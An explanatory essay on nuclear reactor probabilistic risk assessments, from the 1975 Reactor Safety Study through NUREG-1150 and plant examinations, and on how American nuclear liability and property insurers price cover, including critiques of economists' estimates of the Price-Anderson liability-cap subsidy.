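The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of small coolant losses above large ones, but it would have done so equally well if every frequency in the study had been ten times too low. The Kouts committee therefore claimed too much when it described the accident as, in effect, the confirmation of a prediction. Siu and colleagues compare a risk assessment to the statement that seven is the most likely total of two dice, which does not forecast the next roll. They add that an accident of the most likely kind does not prove an assessment right.

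### The reassessment of five plants

Analysts spent the next decade adding hazards that the 1975 study had treated briefly or not at all. The study had included only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Industry-sponsored assessments of the Zion plant in Illinois and Indian Point in New York then introduced detailed fire models and systematic treatment of external events such as earthquakes. A 1990 French study showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as frequent during shutdown or at low power as at full power.

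The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's successor to the Reactor Safety Study was *Severe Accident Risks*, usually known as NUREG-1150. It covered five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Peer reviewers found defects in the method of the 1987 first draft, and the NRC had much of the work redone. The Kouts committee, whose members included Rasmussen, reviewed the second draft.

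For Surry, the median core damage frequency from causes inside the plant fell by a factor of 2.6 from the 1975 estimate. It fell even though the new analysis included leaks from the seals of the main coolant pumps, which made a small loss of coolant ten times as likely as in the old model. The owner had connected safety systems between the plant's two reactors so that each could use the other's, and this more than offset the leaks. Peach Bottom's frequency fell by a factor of 15, partly because the owner had changed the plant and partly because newer calculations showed that a failure to shut down would be less severe.

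The estimated consequences changed even more. The 1975 team had assumed that the containment would fail in every core melt, but the new analysts expected Surry's to stay intact in about four-fifths of core damage accidents. In the worst tenth of core damage accidents at Surry, at least 70% of the core's iodine escaped in the old model and at least 3% in the new one. Most of the remaining risk to the public at Surry came from accidents in which radioactivity bypassed the containment through connected pipes, although these made up only 8% of core damage accidents. An insurer of property outside the plant would therefore care much more about these accidents than about the total core damage frequency.

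### Probabilities from expert opinion

For many questions about how a core melts or a containment breaks, the analysts had neither enough data nor a validated calculation, so they used expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting probabilities from specialists. Trainers taught the panel members how to state their uncertainty, and other specialists presented the evidence. After several weeks of study, each expert gave probability distributions in a private interview and documented the reasons for them. The analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights and sampled from the averages in repeated runs of the risk calculation.

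The Kouts committee preferred expert panels to informal guesses by individual analysts, but it worried that the results might not be reproducible. The panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. Some members had to produce several thousand numbers. On one question, experts judged that equipment would fail 70 to 80% of the time once temperatures exceeded its rated limits, although nobody had calculated how hot the equipment would get.

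A single expert's judgment can substantially change an estimate of earthquake hazard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five experts to weight eight models of how shaking weakens with distance. Four gave one of the models no weight. The fifth, who had devised it, gave it all the weight, so it received 20% in the average. According to the Kouts committee, that 20% was the main reason Livermore's estimates of the hazard were consistently higher than those of the Electric Power Research Institute. The two sets of estimates had reasonably close medians but very different averages.

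Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of a destructive earthquake at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times as high. A premium based on the average would depend almost entirely on the fifth expert's estimate, which might be the only correct one.

One of the Lewis group's main complaints, that the uncertainty ranges were much too narrow, remained unresolved. For Surry, the upper end of the range was 5.8 times the median in 1975 and 5.6 times in the new study. For Peach Bottom, the ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.8. If the group was right about the old ranges, the new ones were probably much too narrow as well. Siu and colleagues explain that published ranges typically cover uncertainty about the inputs, such as failure rates, but not about the model itself or scenarios outside its scope. Most of the newer estimates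 that plant owners submit have no numerical range.

### Assessments of every plant

In 1988, the NRC asked the owners of all American nuclear plants to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a probabilistic risk assessment. The NRC later extended the request to external hazards. Owners have since updated many of these assessments to support requests for licence changes. The table gives core damage frequencies from the main rounds of work. The figures for Surry and Peach Bottom are medians.

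| Assessment | Coverage | Core damage frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Surry, internal events | 1 in 17,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Peach Bottom, internal events | 1 in 34,000 |
| NUREG-1150, second draft, 1989 | Surry, internal events | 1 in 43,000 |
| NUREG-1150, second draft, 1989 | Peach Bottom, internal events | 1 in 530,000 |
| NUREG-1150, second draft, 1989 | Zion, average estimate | 1 in 2,900 |
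| Plant examinations, 1990s | US average, with fires, floods and external hazards | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Owners' estimates, mostly 2008 or later | 61 US reactors, with the same hazards | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000; average 1 in 20,000 |
| New reactor designs, as of 2016 | Various designs | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million |

The rows do not show a simple trend because both the plants and the scope of the assessments changed. The recent average matches the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, but Siu and colleagues call this largely a coincidence, since the 1975 figure included no quantitative estimate for fires, floods or earthquakes. They attribute the improvement since the 1990s to both safer plants and better models. An insurer would want to know how much came from each, because a better model can lower the estimated risk without making accidents less likely.

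The results of the early plant examinations also varied with the analyst. Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared plants of the same design. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri are twins, yet some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core in Callaway's assessment than in Wolf Creek's. Watts Bar in Tennessee was first calculated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than its older sister plant, Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The size of that reduction suggests that much of the original gap came from the modelling, although site conditions and operating practices can also make twin plants differ, as Siu and colleagues emphasise. An insurer that had used the first figures would have charged two similar plants very different premiums.

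Lochbaum blamed a lack of minimum standards, along with assumptions that made the results too optimistic. The assessments assumed that plants complied with safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that designs had no faults, that ageing did no damage and that reactor vessels could not fail, and they ignored spent fuel pools. The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard for risk assessments and a peer review process. These should reduce differences between analysts' results, but they cannot correct an assumption that all analysts share.

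Most of these assessments also lack the estimate of harm that an insurer needs. A Level 1 assessment ends with damage to the core, Level 2 with the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 with the harm to people and land. According to Lochbaum, owners had submitted Level 3 assessments for only a handful of plants as of 2000. Many owners report a large early release frequency, which is the estimated frequency of large releases that happen before people nearby can take protective action. The average in recent submissions was about 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year, roughly a twelfth of the average core damage frequency. Such a release is closer than core damage to the harm that leads to a liability claim, but an insurer would still need an estimate of the damage to calculate expected losses.

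### Very low figures for new designs

American rules require applicants for NRC certification of a reactor design to describe their risk assessment and its results. Designers can use the assessment to find and remove the leading accident sequences, which is a large part of why the risk figures for new designs are so low. Removing these sequences lowers the calculated total but doesn't change how often accidents arise from causes the model omits.

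The lower an estimate of accident frequency, the more it depends on completeness, meaning whether the assessment includes all the ways in which an accident can happen. Suppose analysts have overlooked something that damages a core once in a million reactor-years. For an operating plant with an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, adding it raises the frequency by 2%, to 1 in 19,600. For a new design with an estimate of 1 in 25 million, the frequency becomes 1 in 960,000, or 26 times the published figure.

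The Kouts committee recommended caution with very low core damage frequencies for this reason, and named human error and external events as the main gaps. It trusted a low estimate for large releases more if it came from both a moderately low core damage frequency and a strong containment. A well-designed containment can work whatever caused the core to melt, including causes the analysts missed. Two designs with the same calculated frequency of large releases may therefore deserve different premiums.

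### How the NRC uses the numbers

In 1986, the NRC adopted safety goals that set a broad level of acceptable risk. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Because both risks are laborious to calculate, the NRC usually substitutes large early release frequency for the risk of prompt death and core damage frequency for the risk of cancer. It does not decide cases on these absolute numbers alone, but also considers compliance with its other rules, safety margins, and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

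Many licensing decisions concern a change in risk. An owner may want to keep a pump out of service for longer, for example, so analysts run the plant's model with and without the change. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one per million reactor-years as small. Siu and colleagues point out that the difference is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either total, because both runs use the same model. An invented example shows which errors cancel out:

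| Core damage accidents per million reactor-years | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated by the model | 50 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| True values if the model omits an unrelated earthquake risk | 80 | 80.5 | 0.5 |
| True values if every frequency in the model is ten times too low | 500 | 505 | 5 |

If the model omits the earthquake, the NRC still makes the right decision, but an insurer that relies on the total of 50 charges three-eighths too little. If every frequency is ten times too low, the true increase is no longer small, so the NRC's decision is also wrong and only the ranking is still correct.

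Risk assessment has succeeded most clearly in ranking plants' weaknesses. At Zion, 85% of the calculated core damage frequency came from accidents in which a loss of cooling water made the coolant pump seals fail. The owner promised better seals, a more reliable water supply and new procedures, which the analysts expected to reduce the frequency to about 1 in 20,000. Risk assessments also showed the danger of losing all alternating current, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to withstand such a blackout for a specified time. Both improvements would have been worth making even if the original frequency estimates had been wrong by a factor of several.

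The NRC uses PRA results in one way that resembles pricing. Before it imposes a new requirement on existing plants, its staff may estimate how much radiation exposure the change would prevent on average, convert that into money and compare it with the cost. A tenfold error in the accident frequency makes the estimated benefit wrong by the same factor, but it changes the decision only if it moves the benefit from one side of the cost to the other. A requirement whose benefits are 30 times its costs would still pass, whereas any error in the frequency would change a premium based on it.

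Operating experience supports some of the absolute numbers used in these assessments. Siu and colleagues report that recorded component failure rates were generally consistent with the values analysts had used. Calculated reliability also agreed reasonably well with the records for four of the five types of safety system compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Some early estimates of how often accidents would start, which were based on analysts' judgment, were too high. However, Lochbaum found that the backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors was much less reliable in practice than in risk assessments. All these checks concern events that happen often enough to count. The frequency of core damage accidents also depends on how often several systems fail together and on factors the analysts left out, and records of single parts and systems provide little evidence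 about either.

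## How do nuclear insurers set their premiums?

American insurers began selling nuclear liability policies in 1957, 18 years before the Reactor Safety Study. They had to set prices without a calculated accident frequency, and they kept most of their method after such frequencies became available.

### Pricing by analogy

In the mid-1950s, a $10 million liability policy was a major undertaking, and the world's insurers together would probably have offered no more than $20 million on any one risk. Reactor developers were asking for $50 million to $100 million. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (Butler, 1959) describes how insurers responded by forming pools, in which many companies each take a fixed share of every policy. Two liability pools, one of 141 shareholder-owned companies and the other of 105 mutuals, could together offer $60 million. Their members agreed to insure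 reactors only through the pools. They also excluded reactor accidents from their other liability policies, so that no company would have to pay for the same accident under several policies.

The pools then had to set a price. The Atomic Energy Commission had reported in 1957 that some experts refused to put a number on the chance of a serious accident, while others put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for a large reactor. On a $60 million policy, those odds give an expected loss of between six cents and $600 a year. Butler admitted that setting rates was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants".

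The pools' committees looked at other valuable property that was rarely damaged, such as the suspension bridges around New York and the big ocean liners, but learned nothing conclusive. They also considered what people charged for putting large sums at risk, even when a loss was unlikely. Banks at the time charged a yearly fee for promising a customer a loan on demand, usually 0.25% to 0.5% of the amount. On $60 million, that comes to between $150,000 and $300,000. The pools' quotations for $60 million of cover ranged from $30,500 to $364,000 a year.

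To rank reactors within that range, the pools imagined a reference reactor and priced real ones in relation to it. They considered five factors:

- the type of reactor
- its use, since a research reactor starts and stops often and has more visitors
- its power, which indicates how much damage it could do
- the people and property nearby
- the quality of its containment

These factors set the price of the first $1 million of cover, and standard rules set the price of the rest. For the most expensive reactor, the first $1 million cost $56,000 a year, and each of the next four cost half as much. The total premium was $364,000 a year, which is exactly what results if the price per million then fell to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the first price. On that scale, each $1 million of the last $20 million cost $1,400 a year.

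The pools also set a minimum annual premium for power reactors of $1,000 per million dollars of coverage. At that price, the premiums for one reactor would pay for a total loss every 1,000 years, although even the most pessimistic of the 1957 experts thought a serious accident was 100 times rarer than that. The minimum was a charge for the use of the insurers' money, so a convincing calculation that accidents were rarer still would not have reduced it.

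### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, private insurers would sell at most $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, far too little for the worst accident in that year's Brookhaven report. The Price-Anderson Act, passed the same year, required owners of large power reactors to carry as much cover as private insurers would sell. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two.

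In return for the cap, victims can make simpler claims. The pools' policy for a reactor covers anyone legally responsible for an accident there, except the US government, so victims need not establish whether the operator or a supplier was at fault. After a severe accident, the insurers and the companies they cover also give up most of their usual legal defences. Victims then have to prove only that the radioactive release caused their injury or loss.

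Congress later replaced the government's layer with payments that reactor owners would make after an accident, which would now total $15 billion. If that ran short, each owner would owe up to 5% more, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Victims might have to wait for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take over six years. Congress would have to approve any compensation above the total liability cap, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

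American Nuclear Insurers, the successor to the early liability pools, administers the owners' layer. In 2019 it charged a flat $30,000 per reactor to cover administration and the risk that some owners would default.

The private layer reached $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Most of the increase from the 1957 limit of $60 million is inflation. Arceneaux and colleagues put that limit at $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million that the pool was selling in 2019.

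### Refunds instead of a forecast

The insurers hoped to build a reserve for a catastrophe, but income tax would have taken much of any money they kept. They therefore agreed with the tax authorities on the Industry Credit Rating Plan. Under this plan, most of each premium goes into a fund that can pay only for claims and the cost of handling them. Ten years later, the pool returns any unused money to the policyholders. The refund depends on the whole industry's losses, so an owner who has had claims gets back the same proportion as one who has not.

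Butler noticed that the plan also addressed the concerns of customers who thought the rates too high, because it would correct such rates automatically. It cannot correct rates that are too low, because the pool cannot bill policyholders again if the fund runs out. The insurers therefore have good reason to set the initial premium high, and the owners have less reason to object than they would if the insurers kept the surplus.

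About 75% of each premium now goes into the fund. In 2018 the pool returned $53 million, or 92% of what policyholders had paid into the fund in 2008. For 1957 to 2008 as a whole, refunds come to 62% of the money paid into the fund and 47% of all premiums. The proportion refunded has varied widely, and policyholders got back only 21.5% of their 1989 payments. The insurers keep the fund's investment income, which makes up about half of what they earn on these risks.

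Between 2009 and 2017, policyholders paid $640 million into the fund. Before claims are deducted, that is more than the $450 million limit of one policy. If a single accident had exhausted a policy in 2018, much of the money would have come out of the owners' future refunds. The insurers would have suffered most from a second accident, or from one that happened soon after a series of other claims.

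### How much weight should a good record have?

Separate pools insured the plants themselves. McClure (1968), in *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, explains that the property policies also covered fire and most other hazards, because after an explosion it might be impossible to tell whether a nuclear fault had caused it or resulted from it. These pools could therefore learn from ordinary losses. By the end of 1971, they had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million in losses.

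That record was profitable, but it did not include a disaster. The largest loss had been about $3.5 million, whereas a complete core melt would cost an estimated $30 million even if no radioactivity left the reactor vessel. Some policies had limits of $100 million, more than twice all the premiums the pools had ever earned. The insurers asked five actuaries for a formula that would adjust rates to loss experience while still accounting for the possibility of a severe accident.

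McClure (1972), in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, sets out their answer. They split every loss at $5 million. Up to that amount it was a normal loss, and anything above was an excess loss. They thought ten years of normal losses were enough to rely on completely. For excess losses, they used up to 20 years of experience and gave it a credibility factor, the weight from 0 to 1 that an actuary gives to actual loss experience as against a prior expectation:

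Z = P ÷ (P + K)

Here Z is the credibility factor, P is the premium earned over the 20 years, and K is a constant that determines how quickly experience gains weight. When P equals K, experience and expectation each get half the weight. The actuaries set K at $500 million because they expected the pools to have earned about that much by 1982, and they did not want experience to get half the weight any sooner. They used a table that rounded Z to steps of 0.05.

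The formula works with loss ratios, which are losses divided by premiums. Expenses and profit took 33.6% of the premium, which left an expected loss ratio of 0.664. The actuaries assigned half of this, 0.332, to normal losses and half to excess losses. They then multiplied the standard rates by

[actual normal ratio + Z × actual excess ratio + (1 − Z) × expected excess ratio] ÷ expected total ratio

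In McClure's example, the pools have had $15 million of normal losses on $45 million of premium over ten years, a ratio of 0.333. They have had no excess losses on $48 million of premium since they began, for which the table gives a credibility factor of 0.10. The result is

[0.333 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.332] ÷ 0.664 = 0.951

Policyholders therefore get a 4.9% discount. If the actuaries had relied entirely on the record, with Z equal to 1, they would have halved the rates. The discount for 1972, based on the pools' actual figures, was 7.7%.

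McClure also tested how further losses would affect rates. A $25 million loss in 1972 would have left rates 0.2% below the standard, and a $50 million loss would have put them 6% above it. But $12 million of smaller losses, none larger than $5 million, would have put them 12.7% above, about twice as far as the single $50 million loss. It is reasonable for the formula to give less weight to a single large loss, because one disaster is weak evidence of how often disasters happen.

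The expected excess ratio of 0.332 came from judgment. It was higher than records of large fires suggested because the engineers and underwriters believed that radioactive contamination made catastrophes more likely. The pools were earning $11.5 million of premium a year, so the ratio provided $3.8 million a year for excess losses. That would pay for the excess part of one $100 million loss about every 25 years, across all the plants they insured.

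A PRA could have supplied the prior expectation, which carries 90% of the weight when Z is 0.10. An error in it could have persisted for decades before the pools had earned enough premium for experience to outweigh it.

### What Three Mile Island cost

In *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance*, the insurance brokers Deitchman and King (1976) reported that nuclear insurance rates were much lower by the mid-1970s and that insurers had given large refunds. They credited the industry's safety record and insurers' growing familiarity with the risk.

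When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the liability pools had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the pools had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC. This was about half of the available cover, although the accident released very little radioactivity. The $71 million excludes damage to the plant, which falls under property insurance. The NRC made property insurance compulsory after the accident because it feared that an owner might be unable to pay for a clean-up. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

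The liability insurers raised their limit to $160 million in the same year, and Arceneaux and colleagues describe the price increases as modest. Total premiums rose from $19.2 million in 1978 to $20.3 million in 1979 and $23.0 million in 1980, partly because of the higher limit and general inflation. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which the American pool had not insured, one member company left, but the pool did not change its premiums or reserves. It raised its limit by a fifth in 2017.

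The accident had a more lasting effect on litigation. Lawsuits over radiation injuries had been very rare before 1979, but the publicity and a large jury award in another case, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, encouraged many more. By the end of 2018, the pool had spent about $371 million investigating and defending claims from 243 incidents, including $291 million on ten class actions. It had spent almost two and a half times as much on these costs as on compensation. Three Mile Island remains the only significant nuclear accident to have led to an American liability claim. Most of the other claims concerned exposures of workers or routine releases within legal limits, neither of which is included in a calculation of core damage.

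### Rating a reactor today

American Nuclear Insurers still uses the five factors that Butler listed in 1959, and has added a sixth, the reactor's operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. Both mainly affect how much damage an accident could do, so the premium varies more with the severity of accidents than with their frequency. The pool judges operating history only in relative terms. It compares each reactor's releases, regulatory performance and unusual events with those of all the reactors it insures, and adjusts the premium up or down.

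In 2019 the average premium for $450 million of cover was $987,000 at a site with one reactor, $1.5 million with two and $1.9 million with three. Each extra reactor adds less to the premium because the reactors share the site's limit. Arceneaux and colleagues, who had help from the pool's experts, write that "actuarial assessments are not possible" for this risk. Insurers have to rely instead on underwriting judgment, an informed opinion about a risk where loss statistics are missing.

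Inspections inform that judgment. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how its engineers visit plants to gather information for rating and to recommend ways to reduce the chance and size of a loss. In WTW's *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from an insurance broker, the pool's director of specialty risk engineering, Seth Breitmaier, says each site has an engineering rating factor. This factor can change, and the premium with it, if an owner does not deal properly with a natural hazard, for example. Valuable property nearby can also raise the premium. A data centre beside a reactor would not affect the technical review, but it would add to the possible damage.

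Several companies now want insurance for reactors with unfamiliar fuels and coolants. About three years before the interview, the pool set up a group of underwriters, engineers, lawyers and claims specialists to review them. The length of a review depends on the site, the complexity of the design and the pool's small staff. Former industrial sites can take months, because the pool must be able to distinguish old contamination, which it does not insure, from anything the new plant releases. Breitmaier considers the new designs different but not necessarily riskier, and notes that the pool insured some of their predecessors decades ago.

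The engineers aim to make claims less likely and to be able to defend against those that come. They look closely at how a plant monitors its discharges and groundwater, handles and ships waste, prevents fires and prepares for emergencies. Good monitoring records can help the pool defeat an unfounded claim, which matters because it has spent more on legal defence than on compensation. Breitmaier's account does not mention the very low accident frequencies that designers calculate for new reactors.

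American Nuclear Insurers seems to have come closest to PRA with a method it presented in 1992. *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology* combines traditional insurance assessment with an approach developed through the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The process, which the paper describes as "primarily qualitative", was meant to help the pool's staff decide where to look for risk. PRA may still influence premiums indirectly, because the pool follows the NRC's evaluations of whether a new plant is ready to operate, and the NRC uses PRA widely in its decisions.

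Plant owners have also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures their property. *Errata: Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015), a letter from the finance manager of the South Texas plant, encloses one of the mutual's policies. For the year from April 2014, the plant's two reactors had $1.5 billion of cover for a premium of $4.785 million, a rate on line of 0.32%. The policy also covers storms, floods and earthquakes.

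Unlike the liability pool, the mutual can make up for underpricing by charging its members more after heavy losses. It could charge South Texas up to $47.85 million, ten times the plant's premium, on top of the premium itself. The mutual also plans its capital around a number of accidents rather than their frequency. According to the rating agency AM Best, it aims to be able to pay for two nuclear losses that each reach the full policy limit.

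### Premiums and calculated frequencies

The table gives rates on line for liability cover, before and after refunds. The pool will not settle the refund on 2019 premiums until 2029, so the last two rows use earlier refunds as a guide.

| Policy | Annual cost | Rate on line | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quotation in 1959, $60 million limit | $364,000 | 0.61% | 165 years |
| The same, after the average refund for 1957–75 (46%) | $197,000 | 0.33% | 300 years |
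| Average one-reactor site in 2019, $450 million limit | $987,000 | 0.22% | 460 years |
| The same, after the average refund for 1957–2008 (47%) | $528,000 | 0.12% | 850 years |
| The same, after a refund like that for 2008 (70%) | $296,000 | 0.07% | 1,500 years |

Owners' risk assessments put the average frequency of a large early release at about 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year. If every such release used up a $450 million policy, the expected loss would be $1,800 a year. The 2019 premium is about 550 times that amount, and still about 165 times after a 70% refund. The average calculated frequency of core damage is higher, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. If every core damage accident used up the policy, the expected loss would be $22,500 a year, and the full premium would still be 44 times that amount.

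The premium pays for more than the accidents that engineers model, so it does not show that insurers think accidents are 550 times more frequent than the engineers calculate. About a quarter of it, or $247,000, pays for administration, inspections, taxes, commissions and profit. Investigating and defending claims has cost the pool about 15% of all the premiums it has collected, which would be about $145,000 of this one. The policy also covers risks that a plant's large early release frequency leaves out, including terrorism, transport accidents, slow releases, and accidents like Three Mile Island that cause expensive claims without releasing much radioactive material.

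Much of the rest of the premium covers the cost of keeping capital available. The pool has to be able to pay $450 million at any time, however unlikely it is to need the money. A policy of that size would cost $450,000 a year at the 1959 minimum rate of $1,000 per million of coverage, regardless of the accident frequency. At the lowest stand-by fee banks charged at the time, 0.25%, it would cost $1.1 million, slightly more than the average owner paid in 2019. The insurers have little need to calculate the accident frequency because $450 million is small compared with the pool's 23 member companies' combined surplus, which was more than $300 billion.

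The cost after refunds is no better a guide to what insurers believe. Refunds were large because no catastrophe happened, so the money set aside for one went back to the owners. The insurers also earned interest on that money while they held it. At 4% a year, the $740,000 that an average one-reactor site paid into the fund in 2019 would earn about $355,000 in ten years, more than the $296,000 of the premium left after a 70% refund.

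If the $740,000 annual premium is meant to cover all losses at a one-reactor site, the insurers cannot expect that site to exhaust its $450 million policy more than about once in 600 years. The price would be equally consistent with a true frequency of once in 6,000 years or once in 250,000 years, but economists' estimates of the subsidy in the liability cap depend on which is closer to the truth.

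## What premiums follow from calculated accident probabilities?

Without a cap on liability, a reactor's owner would need insurance for all the damage an accident could cause. Economists and actuaries have calculated what this insurance would cost, mostly to measure how much the cap subsidizes owners. Their estimates for a single reactor range from less than 1,000 francs a year to more than €500 billion.

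### A damage curve fitted to premiums

The American estimates start from the premiums that owners paid. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, found these hard to reconcile with the NRC's risk figures. The average premium was about $800,000 a year, and the insurers' rates implied an average loss of about $35 million per serious accident. If administration took 60% of the premium, the remaining $320,000 would pay for one such accident every 110 reactor-years, 30 times as often as the NRC expected a core melt. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, or that insurers thought accidents were much more likely than the regulator did, or both. The cost of keeping capital available is another possible explanation.

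Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, nevertheless used the premium as evidence of expected losses. They assumed that damage to the public follows a log-logistic curve, on which large losses are rare but never impossible:

chance of damage above L = 1 ÷ (1 + e^a × L^b)

Here L is the damage in millions of dollars, and a and b determine the height and steepness of the curve. To find two unknowns they needed two facts, which Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, sets out:

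- In 1984, owners paid an average of $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of cover. Dubin and Rothwell deducted 30% for the insurers' costs and profit, and treated the other $280,000 as the expected loss.
- In 1985, the NRC put the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of property damage outside the plant, at 1 in 1.25 million per reactor-year.

The subsidy is then the expected damage between the liability cap and $10 billion. Dubin and Rothwell estimate the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the $560 million cap that applied until 1982, and at $22 million under the $7 billion cap of 1988.

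### Two corrections

In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance policy. *Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) explains that the earlier calculation assumed the policy paid only for accidents with total damage below $160 million. In fact, it pays the first $160 million of any accident, however large. Part of the $280,000 therefore covers disasters, which implies that they are less likely than Dubin and Rothwell calculated. Correcting the error reduces the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million before the 1988 amendment and $2.3 million after it, so the original estimates were four to ten times too high.

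The correct terms also allow a quick check of both estimates. If insurers expect to pay $280,000 a year, accidents that use up the $160 million cannot happen more than once in about 570 reactor-years. Even if every one of them did $10 billion of damage, the part above the old cap would average only $16.5 million a year. The original estimate of $60 million therefore cannot follow from its own inputs. The corrected estimate of $13.3 million would require most of these large accidents to be close to the worst case, but the NRC thought the worst case was about 2,000 times rarer than that.

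Horst found that the reason was a factor both pairs of economists had left out of the formula for the curve's density, which gives the probability of each particular amount of damage. With the complete formula, a is 2.61, b is 1.24, and the subsidy is $33,000 a year before the amendment and $3,000 after it.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor-year, old cap | Subsidy per reactor-year, after 1988 |
|---|---|---|
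| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, insurance terms corrected | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, formula also corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, with a lower accident frequency | $239,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, with a $500 billion worst case as well | $5.1 million | $3.4 million |

Even the corrected curve is hard to believe, because it gives each reactor a 6.8% chance per year of an accident with more than $1 million of damage outside the plant, or about seven such accidents a year among 100 reactors. Horst therefore fixed that chance at about 1 in 1,750 and refitted the rest of the curve, which raised the subsidy under the old cap sevenfold. Horst then raised the worst-case damage to $500 billion without changing its probability, partly because the NRC's $10 billion left out deaths and illness. This raised the subsidy under the later $7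 billion cap about a thousandfold. The earlier estimate had depended largely on the assumed maximum, since a $10 billion worst case left at most $3 billion of damage uncovered.

Horst also questioned whether uncovered damage is the right measure of a subsidy. An owner who faced full liability might close the plant, and would then lose only its profits. The liability cap therefore can't be worth more to the owner than those profits, however large the possible damage. But a charge meant to reflect the harm to other people must still include all the expected damage.

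### The same method in Canada and Switzerland

Heyes and Liston-Heyes also studied a reactor at Darlington in Ontario. Its owner paid C$125,000 in 1995 to insure its liability, which Canadian law capped at C$75 million. After the same 30% deduction, the expected insured loss was C$87,500. Ontario Hydro, which ran the plant, estimated the chance of the worst type of accident at about 1 in 260,000 per reactor-year, while other estimates ranged from 1 in 1.2 million to more than 1 in 91,000. The economists therefore used probabilities of 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, with damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion.

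The resulting subsidy ranged from C$670,000 to C$208 million per reactor-year, or 0.01 to 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heyes and Liston-Heyes concluded that the subsidy was typically below 1 cent, less than the 3.5 cents of environmental harm another study attributed to coal.

These figures seem to result from the same mistake in the formula. For a C$10 billion accident with a chance of 1 in a million, the published expected damage above the cap is C$10.3 million a year. Expected damage that high would require a C$10 billion accident about every 1,000 reactor-years. Solving the two equations with the complete formula gives about C$58,000 a year.

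It is difficult to extrapolate a premium to higher amounts of damage, even slightly higher ones. Schmeiser and Gatzert (2009), in *Berechnung der Bundesprämie im Entwurf der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung*, compared methods for the Swiss energy office, which needed a price for government cover on top of private policies. For accident damage between 1 billion and 1.8 billion francs at one plant, fitted curves gave a premium of 29,000 to 90,000 francs a year. Assuming that any nuclear accident would exhaust the cover gave 865,000 francs. They recommended the second method, although it was cruder, because without loss data the curves only looked precise.

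Heyes came to distrust his own results. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (Heyes, 2002), he wrote that the method assumes the insurer knows the true probability of an accident and has set the premium accordingly. Nobody knows that probability, so the problem is one of "symmetric ignorance". By then, an expert witness had cited Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million figure in a Canadian court case over the country's liability cap.

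Heyes guessed that the American subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, this is $40 million to $2.4 billion a year. If a worst-case accident costs $100 billion, the figure he used, such an accident would have to happen once every 2,500 reactor-years to justify the bottom of his range and once every 42 to justify the top. He also put the 1998 estimate at 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, but $2.3 million spread over 8 billion kilowatt-hours is only about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour.

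### Saving up for a €6 trillion accident

Three weeks after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011) put the cover needed for one reactor at €6.09 trillion, a far higher figure. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose industry competes with nuclear power, had commissioned the German study from Versicherungsforen Leipzig, a university spin-off that works with insurers.

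They reached this sum by collecting published damage estimates and, for most types of harm, giving half the total weight to the highest one. For fatal cancers, the estimates ran from €81 billion to €7.5 trillion. The average across German plants was €5.76 trillion, and a simulation of the worst case, with a safety margin, raised it to €6.09 trillion.

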